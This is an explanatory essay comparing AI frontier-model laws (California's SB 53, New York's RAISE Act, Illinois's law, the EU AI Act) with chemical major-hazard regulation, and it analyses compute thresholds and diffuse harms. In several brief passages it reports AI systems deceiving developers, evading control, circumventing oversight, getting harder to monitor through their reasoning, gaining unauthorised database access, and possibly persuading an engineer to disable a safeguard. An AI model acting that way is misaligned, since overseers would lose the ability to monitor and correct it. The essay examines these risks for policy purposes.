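# What AI governance can borrow from major-hazard regulation and where it fails

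## What is major-hazard regulation, and what rules does AI have now?

Major-hazard regulation is the part of safety law that governs activities in which a rare accident could kill many people or do severe damage. It applies to chemical plants that store toxic or explosive substances and to offshore oil and gas platforms. The law makes one company, the duty holder, responsible for controlling the hazard, and requires a public authority to check that it does. Since 2024, legislators in Europe and the United States have written rules for the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which they think could also cause such accidents. These rules include rough counterparts of several major-hazard duties, though they often require much less.

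### Why ordinary safety rules miss rare disasters

Most workplace safety law deals with harm that happens often, such as falls, cuts and crushed fingers. Employers can see from their injury figures whether their precautions are working, and inspectors can see a missing guardrail. Catastrophes are too rare for accident records to provide this feedback. Suppose a well-run plant would have a disastrous gas release on average once in 10,000 years of operation, and a badly run one once in 1,000 years. Over a working life of 30 years, the well-run plant has a 99.7% chance of never having the accident, and the badly run plant has a 97% chance. Although the badly run plant is ten times as dangerous, the two will almost certainly have identical records of such releases.

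Counting minor injuries does not fill the gap, because minor injuries and major accidents have different causes. Gloves and handrails prevent cuts and falls, but preventing a gas release depends on controlling corrosion, keeping valves and alarms working, and following up odd pressure readings. Many of the victims of a gas release would be neighbours, whom rules about employees protect only incidentally.

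Major-hazard law therefore requires the company to show in advance that it has the danger under control. European and British law relies mainly on goal-setting regulation, which states the result and leaves the company to choose and justify the means. Prescriptive rules instead state the means, such as fitting a relief valve of a given size to every tank and testing it every twelve months. Britain's Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) require every operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. British regulators interpret this as a duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the company must keep cutting risk until a further cut would cost grossly more than it is worth.

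The case for setting goals is that plants vary, designs change faster than regulations, and the people who run a plant know it better than any official. A company that only has to follow a list may also stop thinking about safety once it has completed the list. But goal-setting works only if the regulator employs people who can find the flaws in a technical argument, and it leaves honest companies unsure when they have done enough. In practice, the British system mixes the two approaches. The regulator publishes detailed guidance, and a company that departs from recognised good practice has to explain why its own method is at least as good.

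### One chlorine site from start to finish

A company that wants to store 60 tonnes of liquid chlorine at a new plant on the edge of an English town would face the full set of duties under the COMAH regulations, because 25 tonnes of chlorine is enough to bring a site into the "upper tier". COMAH carried the European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 into British law, and Britain kept the framework in substance after leaving the EU.

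Before construction, the company first notifies the competent authority, which in England is the Health and Safety Executive acting jointly with the Environment Agency. It reports who will run the site, where the site is, and how much chlorine it will hold, in what form and for what purpose. It also identifies anything in the surroundings that could start an accident or make one worse, such as a fuel depot next door. Separately, the company needs consent from the local planning authority, which takes the Executive's advice on the danger to people living nearby.

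The next step is the safety report, the chemical industry's version of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company's engineers work through what could go wrong, such as a transfer hose splitting or a tanker driver pulling away while still connected. For each event, they estimate how much chlorine would escape, how far the cloud would drift in different weather and how many people it would reach. Then they describe the safeguards, called barriers, that should stop each chain of events, and the management system that keeps those barriers working.

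The authority examines the report and sends the company its conclusions. The company must wait for these before it builds the plant, then submit a fuller report and wait again before it brings the plant into use. The authority must prohibit operation if the company's measures are seriously deficient, but it does not certify the plant as safe, and the company remains responsible throughout. The company reviews the report at least every five years, and sooner if it plans a change that could significantly affect the danger.

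Once the plant is running, inspectors check it against the report. The Seveso Directive requires a visit to each upper-tier site every year, unless the authority has set a different interval based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. An inspector may check the maintenance records for a chlorine detector, then ask the person on shift what they would do if it sounded. Inspectors can order improvements, stop the work or prosecute, and the company pays for much of the authority's time.

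Emergency plans must be ready before the chlorine arrives. The company writes one for the site and gives the local authority the information it needs to write an off-site plan, which covers accidents whose effects cross the site boundary. Both must test their plans at least every three years. People near the plant automatically receive instructions on what to do if chlorine is released.

If chlorine does escape in a major accident, the company informs the competent authority. The authority investigates the technical, organisational and managerial causes and recommends how to prevent a repeat. The company then has to revisit its safety report. EU governments also send accounts of serious accidents to a database run by the European Commission, so that operators in Spain can learn from a failure in Poland.

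The rules are stricter for offshore platforms in British waters, where nobody may operate an installation until the regulator has accepted the operator's safety case. An independent verifier also checks the equipment on which safety depends. The nearest American counterparts for chemical plants are the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) process-safety standard, which protects workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency's risk management programme, which covers people and the environment beyond the site. Both require companies to analyse their hazards, but neither requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a plant can operate.

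### What binds AI developers in December 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer. Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that legislators use the term to single out a small group of models that could pose unusually serious risks, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The line is hard to draw because a wide definition burdens harmless models. Current laws draw it largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Three American states set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25.

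Most of these laws centre on the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A typical framework names a capability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. It describes the tests for that capability, sets a threshold for the results, and lists the safeguards the developer promises to have in place before it releases a model that crosses the threshold. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on making such documents the basis of regulation.

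California was the first American state to act. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters) and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

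SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

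New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a broader bill in December 2025, though she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it into line with California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, but shortens the reporting time to 72 hours. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services.

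Illinois's law, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party for a yearly audit. Neither California nor New York imposes this duty, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the auditor sees unredacted documents, reports on the developer's internal controls and may have no financial interest in the developer. But the auditor judges whether the developer complied with the law's requirements, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework exactly. The supply of auditors is also at an early stage. California passed two measures in 2026 to set standards for auditors and to register them (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

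The EU's AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose models in the Union and places further duties on those whose models carry systemic risk. These suppliers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to comply. Its signatories write a safety framework and send a report on each systemic-risk model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these rules. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures since 2 August 2026. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

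| Jurisdiction | Whom the rules cover | What developers must write | Who reads it | What the authorities can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (enforceable since August 2026) | Suppliers of general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic risk | Technical documentation and a training-data summary; for systemic risk, also evaluations and incident reports. Code signatories add a framework and model reports | AI Office | Access to documents and models, corrective measures, fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
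| California (since January 2026) | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports within 15 days | The public; Office of Emergency Services for summaries and incidents | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including breach of the developer's own framework |
| New York (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
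| Illinois (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly audit report | The public, an outside auditor, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | As in New York, including for a missing audit |
| Britain | Nobody, by statute | Nothing specific to frontier models | The AI Security Institute, where developers cooperate | Nothing specific to frontier models |

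In December 2026, only the European and Californian rules are in force. Britain has long experience with major hazards but relies on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. Its AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to share. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release.

The United States has no federal statute of this kind either. An executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* reports that the order led several states, including Colorado and Texas, to repeal or narrow their legislation. It did not stop the three frontier laws. In June 2026, two members of Congress floated a draft bill that would create a federal regime on the same model. In preparation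 for federal rules, all three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that, for now, the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because frontier developers will operate in those states anyway.

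The American laws are weak where the chemical rules that govern the chlorine site are strong. New York's disclosure statement resembles a chemical site's notification, but it records names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about what the model can do. None of the three statutes makes a developer wait for an official to read its framework and reach a conclusion. A penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large company. The European rules are closer to the chemical regime because a regulator receives the model report and can act on it, though the supplier can release the model without waiting for an answer.

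The deeper difference is who sets the goal. COMAH requires companies to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents, but lets them choose the measures. SB 53 requires a developer to state how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, to do what it stated, and to be truthful about it, but does not set how low the risk must be. An official can therefore punish a developer for breaking its commitments, but has no grounds to object if those commitments were too weak.

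Supporters think this is the right order. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey also groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and he considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma about evidence, in which early rules may entrench the wrong policy but late ones may leave society exposed. On this view, SB 53 exists partly to produce evidence for better rules. This is a good defence of SB 53 as a first step but a weaker defence of stopping there, and the Carnegie paper itself says that the law should not be the last chapter.

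### How a frontier model differs from a chlorine tank

The rest of the chemical regime is harder to copy, first because the harm an AI model could do is hard to measure. Toxicologists know roughly what dose of chlorine kills, and engineers have tested equations for how a cloud spreads, so they can estimate the harm from 60 tonnes in a given place. No comparable method converts a system's training compute or test scores into a number of casualties. Even the test scores depend on judgements of a kind that nobody has to make to find out whether chlorine is poisonous. When OpenAI tested the capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted a refusal to carry out a dangerous request as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Martino Lena calls this a defensible choice about which error to prefer.

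A chlorine plant also does one thing, and its engineers can list the main ways it might fail, whereas a general-purpose model writes software in one company and answers patients' questions in another. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing it at the developer, and that developers cannot do the job alone. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) distinguishes more sharply between use and development. It argues that regulating how AI is used within a country is feasible and already under way, but that structural features of the global race to build more capable systems weaken traditional regulatory tools.

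Reviewing a safety report every five years is sensible for steel tanks, but AI risks change faster. SB 53 was barely a year old when Ziosi and the Carnegie group wrote that once-hypothetical risks had been documented, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

Location matters almost as much. Every step in the chlorine story depended on a fixed site. The planners knew who lived nearby, the inspector knew where to go and the local authority knew which streets to warn. But a developer can run the same AI model in many data centres at once, and anyone can download, copy and alter an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. The New York law therefore covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, wherever its developer is based.

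Finally, people who want to misuse an AI model look for ways past its safeguards, and the model itself may respond to those safeguards, whereas chlorine behaves the same way whatever valves surround it. The American legislators evidently took this seriously, since they told developers to plan for models that circumvent oversight. In its published safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment, its disposition to act as its developers intend, as the main safeguard.

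## Which AI harms resemble a major accident?

Chemicals harm people in several ways, but major-hazard law covers only sudden accidents. California's SB 53 has a similar limit. How much this limit matters depends on which AI harms happen as accidents and whether other laws cover the rest.

### What the law counts as a major accident

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called Seveso III, defines a major accident as an occurrence "such as a major emission, fire, or explosion". The occurrence must result from uncontrolled developments while a covered site is operating, involve a dangerous substance, and lead to serious danger to human health or the environment, even if nobody is hurt. The danger may be immediate or delayed, on the site or beyond it.

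The definition of a major accident gives no number of victims. The Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Major accident hazards* (2022) calls the similar wording in the previous directive "not precise". This vagueness matters little because the law covers a site based on the quantity of chemicals it holds, not on a forecast of deaths.

The European Union sets numerical thresholds for the accidents that governments must report to the European Commission. An accident must be reported if it kills one person, causes at least €2 million of damage on the site, or puts one person from outside the site in hospital for at least 24 hours. The accidental release of at least 5% of a substance's upper-tier quantity, which is 1.25 tonnes for chlorine, must also be reported, even if the substance reaches no one.

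California's figures are far higher. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The figures are not quite comparable, because the European ones trigger a report after an accident, while the Californian ones describe the danger that a developer must assess beforehand. SB 53 does require reports of some smaller events, such as a loss of control that injures one person.

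To meet the test in California's SB 53, an incident must reach the Act's threshold for harm and also involve something on its list: help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without human supervision, or a model evading control. If a chatbot told thousands of patients to take the wrong dose of a heart drug and 60 of them died, the deaths would exceed the threshold. But SB 53 would not require the developer to assess that risk, because bad medical advice is not on the list.

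Seveso III also leaves out military sites, radiation hazards, pipelines and most transport. Other laws cover several of these exclusions. Nuclear regulators deal with radiation, and transport rules apply to tankers on the road. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. It is less clear which regulator would deal with the wrong drug doses. Medical-device law applies to software sold for treating patients, but it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

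### How chemical law divides the work

Different rules cover different risks at a refinery that handles benzene, a flammable liquid that can cause leukaemia. Seveso III and COMAH cover a tank rupture in which the vapour ignites. The refinery's environmental permit limits the small amounts of vapour that escape on an ordinary day and requires the company to monitor them. Occupational health law covers what workers breathe over a career. In Britain, it limits their average exposure over an eight-hour shift to one part of benzene per million parts of air.

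Each regime relies on different evidence. A pollution inspector can read a meter, and an occupational hygienist can measure a worker's exposure with a sampling badge. A COMAH inspector is concerned with an accident that has not happened and probably never will, so they have to judge whether the company has thought of what could go wrong and whether its safeguards would hold.

Whether a harm counts as a major accident depends on how the substance escapes, not on how quickly it does damage. The directive is named after a 1976 release of dioxin from a factory near Seveso, Italy. The release killed nobody at the time, and doctors followed the residents' health for decades. Leukaemia that develops after years of breathing low levels of benzene may be just as serious, but it is not the result of an accident.

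### Sorting AI harms

The same question, whether something identifiable went wrong at a particular moment, sorts many AI harms quickly.

| Harm | Is there a single event? | Could it meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help to someone who releases a pathogen | Yes | Yes |
| A model attacks a hospital network without human oversight | Yes | Yes, if the harm is large enough |
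| A chatbot gives many patients the wrong drug dose | One fault, many separate injuries | No, whatever the death toll |
| A model extorts money from thousands of firms | One campaign, many separate crimes | Unclear |
| A chatbot gradually shifts its users' political opinions | No | No |
| A hiring system rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group | No | No |

The pathogen release differs from a chemical accident in that somebody intends it. SB 53 is broader than Seveso III here, because an attacker can succeed without the developer losing control of anything.

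The hardest cases are in the middle of the table. A model can run in thousands of places at once, so one fault can cause thousands of small injuries that nobody connects. If a model extorted $200,000 from each of 10,000 firms, the total would be $2 billion. SB 53 does not define "incident", so an official could count the campaign as one incident while the developer argued it was 10,000. The closest chemical parallel is a contaminated batch of medicine or paint, which product-safety law handles with a recall.

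The theft of model weights is clearly an event, and it resembles a loss of containment. But under California's SB 53, it counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the copies may be anywhere. The European rule for chlorine, by contrast, is based on the quantity that escaped.

### Persuasion and voting information

Political persuasion by AI is a well-measured example of a possible harm that doesn't come from a single event. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Over eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly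 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The larger figure fits earlier experiments in which people agreed to be argued with. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems reliably beat champion debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in surveys of 19,145 people that chatbots also outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that this persuasive power has not shown up outside the studies. One reason,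 according to Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy.

I would not dismiss the 1 point, though.

Even a shift this small could matter across many users. If the maker of a popular chatbot pushed 10 million users in the same direction with the same effect, about 100,000 would change their answer, which is more than the margin in many close elections. But votes may be harder to change than views on an economic policy, and an eight-week experiment on one policy cannot show the effect of several years of exposure.

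SB 53 would not require a developer to report such a campaign, because the campaign kills nobody and destroys no property, and the Act's rule on deception covers models that deceive their developers, not their users. Persuasion could still lead to an acute accident. Tadepalli describes the fear that an AI system could convince people to act on its behalf, and it might only need to convince one engineer to switch off a safeguard.

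The harm from poor voting information is also diffuse. According to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots daily, and the small share who knowingly use them for political information is likely to grow. States United's *AI and Elections* describes two rounds of tests with voters' questions. The first collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI across six states in autumn 2025, and the second collected 402 across three states in early 2026. In both rounds, the chatbots did not consistently direct voters to authoritative sources. A voter who gets a bad answer may miss a deadline, or may check elsewhere and lose five minutes. Neither outcome is close to a threshold of 50 casualties, and even many missed votes added together would not be a single incident.

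But a few hundred questions were enough to find the problem, and developers can correct it and test again. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reported that by October 2026 ChatGPT was drawing on registration deadlines and polling locations that Democracy Works compiles with election officials. Finding and correcting these errors is much closer to monitoring a refinery's daily emissions than to preventing an explosion. A regulator could set an acceptable error rate and sample the answers every month, without requiring anyone to work out how a disaster might happen.

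### Can small harms build up to a catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that slow harms can also end in existential catastrophe. This means human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover, which is far worse than any major accident. In the paper's "decisive" account, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. In its "accumulative" account, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until it collapses under a shock that it could once have absorbed.

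Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative account with a scenario set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices give attackers a way into larger networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and people who no longer trust their governments riot. Regional conflicts grow into wars while other countries are too busy with their own crises to help.

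One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 went from a regional outbreak to a global emergency. The pandemic shows that shocks spread, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence for a collapse without recovery. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, but acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which early signals would show that a society was close to collapse. The persuasion results also give some reason to doubt that covert manipulation would be as powerful as the scenario assumes.

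The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles one in chemical plants, where corrosion thins a pipe for years until an ordinary pressure surge bursts it. A COMAH inspector can look for the thin pipe because it belongs to the company and is on its site. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the damage is to public trust, employment and the security of other people's devices, which no AI developer owns or inspects. SB 53 could apply to the final cyberattack if a frontier model carried it out without human oversight. It would not cover the years of misinformation that made the blackouts so destructive, and some of that misinformation might come from models too small to fall under the Act.

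Seveso III has a modest provision for dangers that no single company can see. Authorities must identify groups of sites whose closeness could make an accident more likely or worse, and the operators must exchange information. Under an AI version, authorities might look for hospitals, banks and power companies that all depend on the same model. This would be harder, because inspectors can find neighbouring chemical plants on a map, while a company's dependence on a model may be hidden in software it bought from a supplier.

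Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, the paper recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data much as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole banking system. A major-accident regime could provide part of the central oversight, but it would be a poor substitute for the network.

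### Does a focus on catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The dispute over priorities is older than the frontier laws. Kasirzadeh recalls a 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, compared his worries with those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias. He said their worries were different and hers were not "existentially serious". People who work on discrimination or surveillance have reason to dislike that ranking, because legislators' time and regulators' staff are limited, and a company that complies with a catastrophe law can tell the public its models are already regulated.

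Those who favour separate regimes can point to what legislatures have done. California enacted SB 53 in autumn 2025 as part of a package of more than a dozen AI laws (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) found that some states were considering bills on frontier models while others focused on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Chemical law offers an older precedent. A refinery answers to separate accident, pollution and workplace regulators, and Seveso III requires authorities to accept equivalent information that a company has already submitted under other EU laws, which reduces duplication.

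However, laws that pass do not always survive. Colorado's AI law, which was aimed at discrimination by automated systems, was among those repealed or narrowed after the federal executive order. The pressure came from Washington and not from people worried about catastrophe, so this is not good evidence of crowding out. But it weakens the reply that other regimes will take care of present harms. Those regimes protect people only if they are in force and somebody checks compliance, as with the benzene limits for refinery workers.

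## Can training compute serve as a hazard threshold?

Every duty at the chlorine site followed from one figure, the weight of chlorine it would hold. Legislators have adopted a similar figure for AI, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both are easy to write into a statute, but the weight of a chemical is much more closely tied to harm than the number of operations is.

### How Seveso counts

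Annex I of the Seveso III Directive lists dangerous substances, some by name and some by category, such as gases that are toxic to inhale. Each entry has a threshold in tonnes, and most have two. A site that reaches the first belongs to the lower tier. Its operator must notify the authorities, write a policy for preventing major accidents and run a management system to carry it out. A site that reaches the second belongs to the upper tier, which also requires a safety report, emergency plans and informing neighbours.

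The threshold quantities are lower for more dangerous substances. A site comes under the law if it holds at least 0.1 tonnes of arsenic trioxide or 20 tonnes of bromine. Ammonium nitrate has four entries, with lower-tier thresholds from 10 to 5,000 tonnes, because some grades explode far more readily than others.

Many sites hold modest amounts of several substances. For example, a site with a cold store and a water-treatment works might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia. Under the directive's addition rule, each quantity is divided by the threshold for that substance, and the site is covered if the results add up to 1 or more.

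| Substance | On site | Share of lower-tier threshold | Share of upper-tier threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 tonnes | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 | 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 |
| Ammonia | 25 tonnes | 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 | 25 ÷ 200 = 0.125 |
| Sum | | 1.1 | 0.365 |

Neither gas reaches a threshold alone, but together they put the site in the lower tier. The operator calculates separate sums for health hazards, fire and explosion hazards, and environmental hazards, so that a poison is not added to a substance that is only flammable. Splitting the chlorine among several tanks would not lower the total, which by law includes everything at the location under the operator's control.

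### How AI laws count

A model learns from text split into tokens, each a short word or part of one. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size. The total is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk (10^25) and below California's threshold (10^26). An inspector could check the figure against the developer's computing bills, which should show a run of 65 days if 16,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

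The EU has two tiers, as Seveso does. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose and therefore subject to documentation duties. Heavier duties begin at 10^25 operations. California also has two tiers. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a frontier developer, the first tier, as soon as it starts training a model above the compute threshold. The second tier depends on the company's revenue.

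Both laws add up the operations from the different stages of making a model, including later fine-tuning by the same developer. (The next section discusses who is responsible when someone else modifies the model.) But neither adds one model to another. A developer with ten separate models of 5 × 10^25 operations each has used five times California's threshold in total but has no frontier model. A second full tank of chlorine doubles the quantity, but running a million copies of a model instead of one doesn't change its training compute, which measures the work of making the model, however widely people then use it.

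### Why the AI threshold drifts

A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous in 2026 as it was in 1976. A tank twice the size can release twice as much, and engineers can calculate where the cloud would go. The threshold is crude because it ignores whether the tank stands in a desert or next to a school, but it doesn't become cruder over time. EU legislators have to pass an amendment to change the quantities in Annex I, and this slow procedure does little harm because the chemistry stays the same.

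Training compute is linked to harm less directly. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and some capabilities make it more dangerous. Researchers know the first two relationships only from measuring past models, and developers are paid to change them by finding better algorithms and cleaner data to get more capability from the same number of operations.

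*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall from 10^26 operations to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two, dropping below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. Such estimates are rough, but even at half that rate, threefold a year, the requirement would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, only just above the EU's threshold.

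How developers use their operations matters too. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, it tries tasks and the training process rewards good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A model can also use more computing time on each answer after its release, which neither law counts.

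AI regulators can respond to the drift by lowering the threshold or by letting it rise, a choice chemical regulators never have to make. If the worry is a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as efficiency rises. A threshold of 10^26 that fell sixfold a year would reach 7.7 × 10^22 in four years, which is below the level at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose. The law would then cover many small companies and university laboratories. If the worry is models that are ahead of everyone else's defences, the threshold can rise with the frontier. Letting it rise is more plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the newest models too, than for pathogens, where a vaccine may take months.

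### Most Claude models of 2026 fall below California's line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the later stages of training.

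The duties in California's SB 53 concern frontier models, which exclude any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. On a plain reading, the Act therefore did not require a transparency report for most of the Claude models released in its first year. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect.

The laws may still cover Anthropic, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer and "most" leaves room for exceptions. A reply to backslashN's post suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute, though this is a guess. Anthropic also publishes safety reports on its models whether or not a statute requires them. A less careful company with equally efficient methods could stay below the threshold and publish nothing.

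The European threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers most of these models, although Kaplan gave only an upper limit and backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less". The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as carrying systemic risk, using criteria that include the model's benchmark results and number of business users. It can also change the threshold without waiting for Parliament to pass a new act.

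California considered giving its Attorney General a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers SB 53 covers, but amendments removed it, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature. The EU changes its chemical thresholds in roughly the same way. That process works for chemicals, but it may be too slow for a compute threshold, which loses five-sixths of its meaning as a measure of hazard in a year.

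The under-inclusion also troubles people who want international limits on AI, because several proposals depend on monitoring the very large computing clusters that frontier training was thought to need. If a smaller cluster can train an equally capable model, backslashN argues, unmonitored computing could become dangerous soon or may be so already.

### The case for keeping compute anyway

The arguments over compute thresholds were well developed before these figures came out. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended compute as a first filter. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, because they have to buy or rent the chips. Counting the operations takes little work, and an outsider with access to the records can check the count. The filter exempts the great majority of developers, whose models are far too small to matter,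 from further examination. Heim and Koessler thought compute should pick out the models that deserve a closer look, but should not decide by itself which safeguards a model needs.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed compute threshold. Smaller models were already outperforming larger ones, and improvements after pretraining could add capability with little extra compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the technology and an index that combines several measures of risk.

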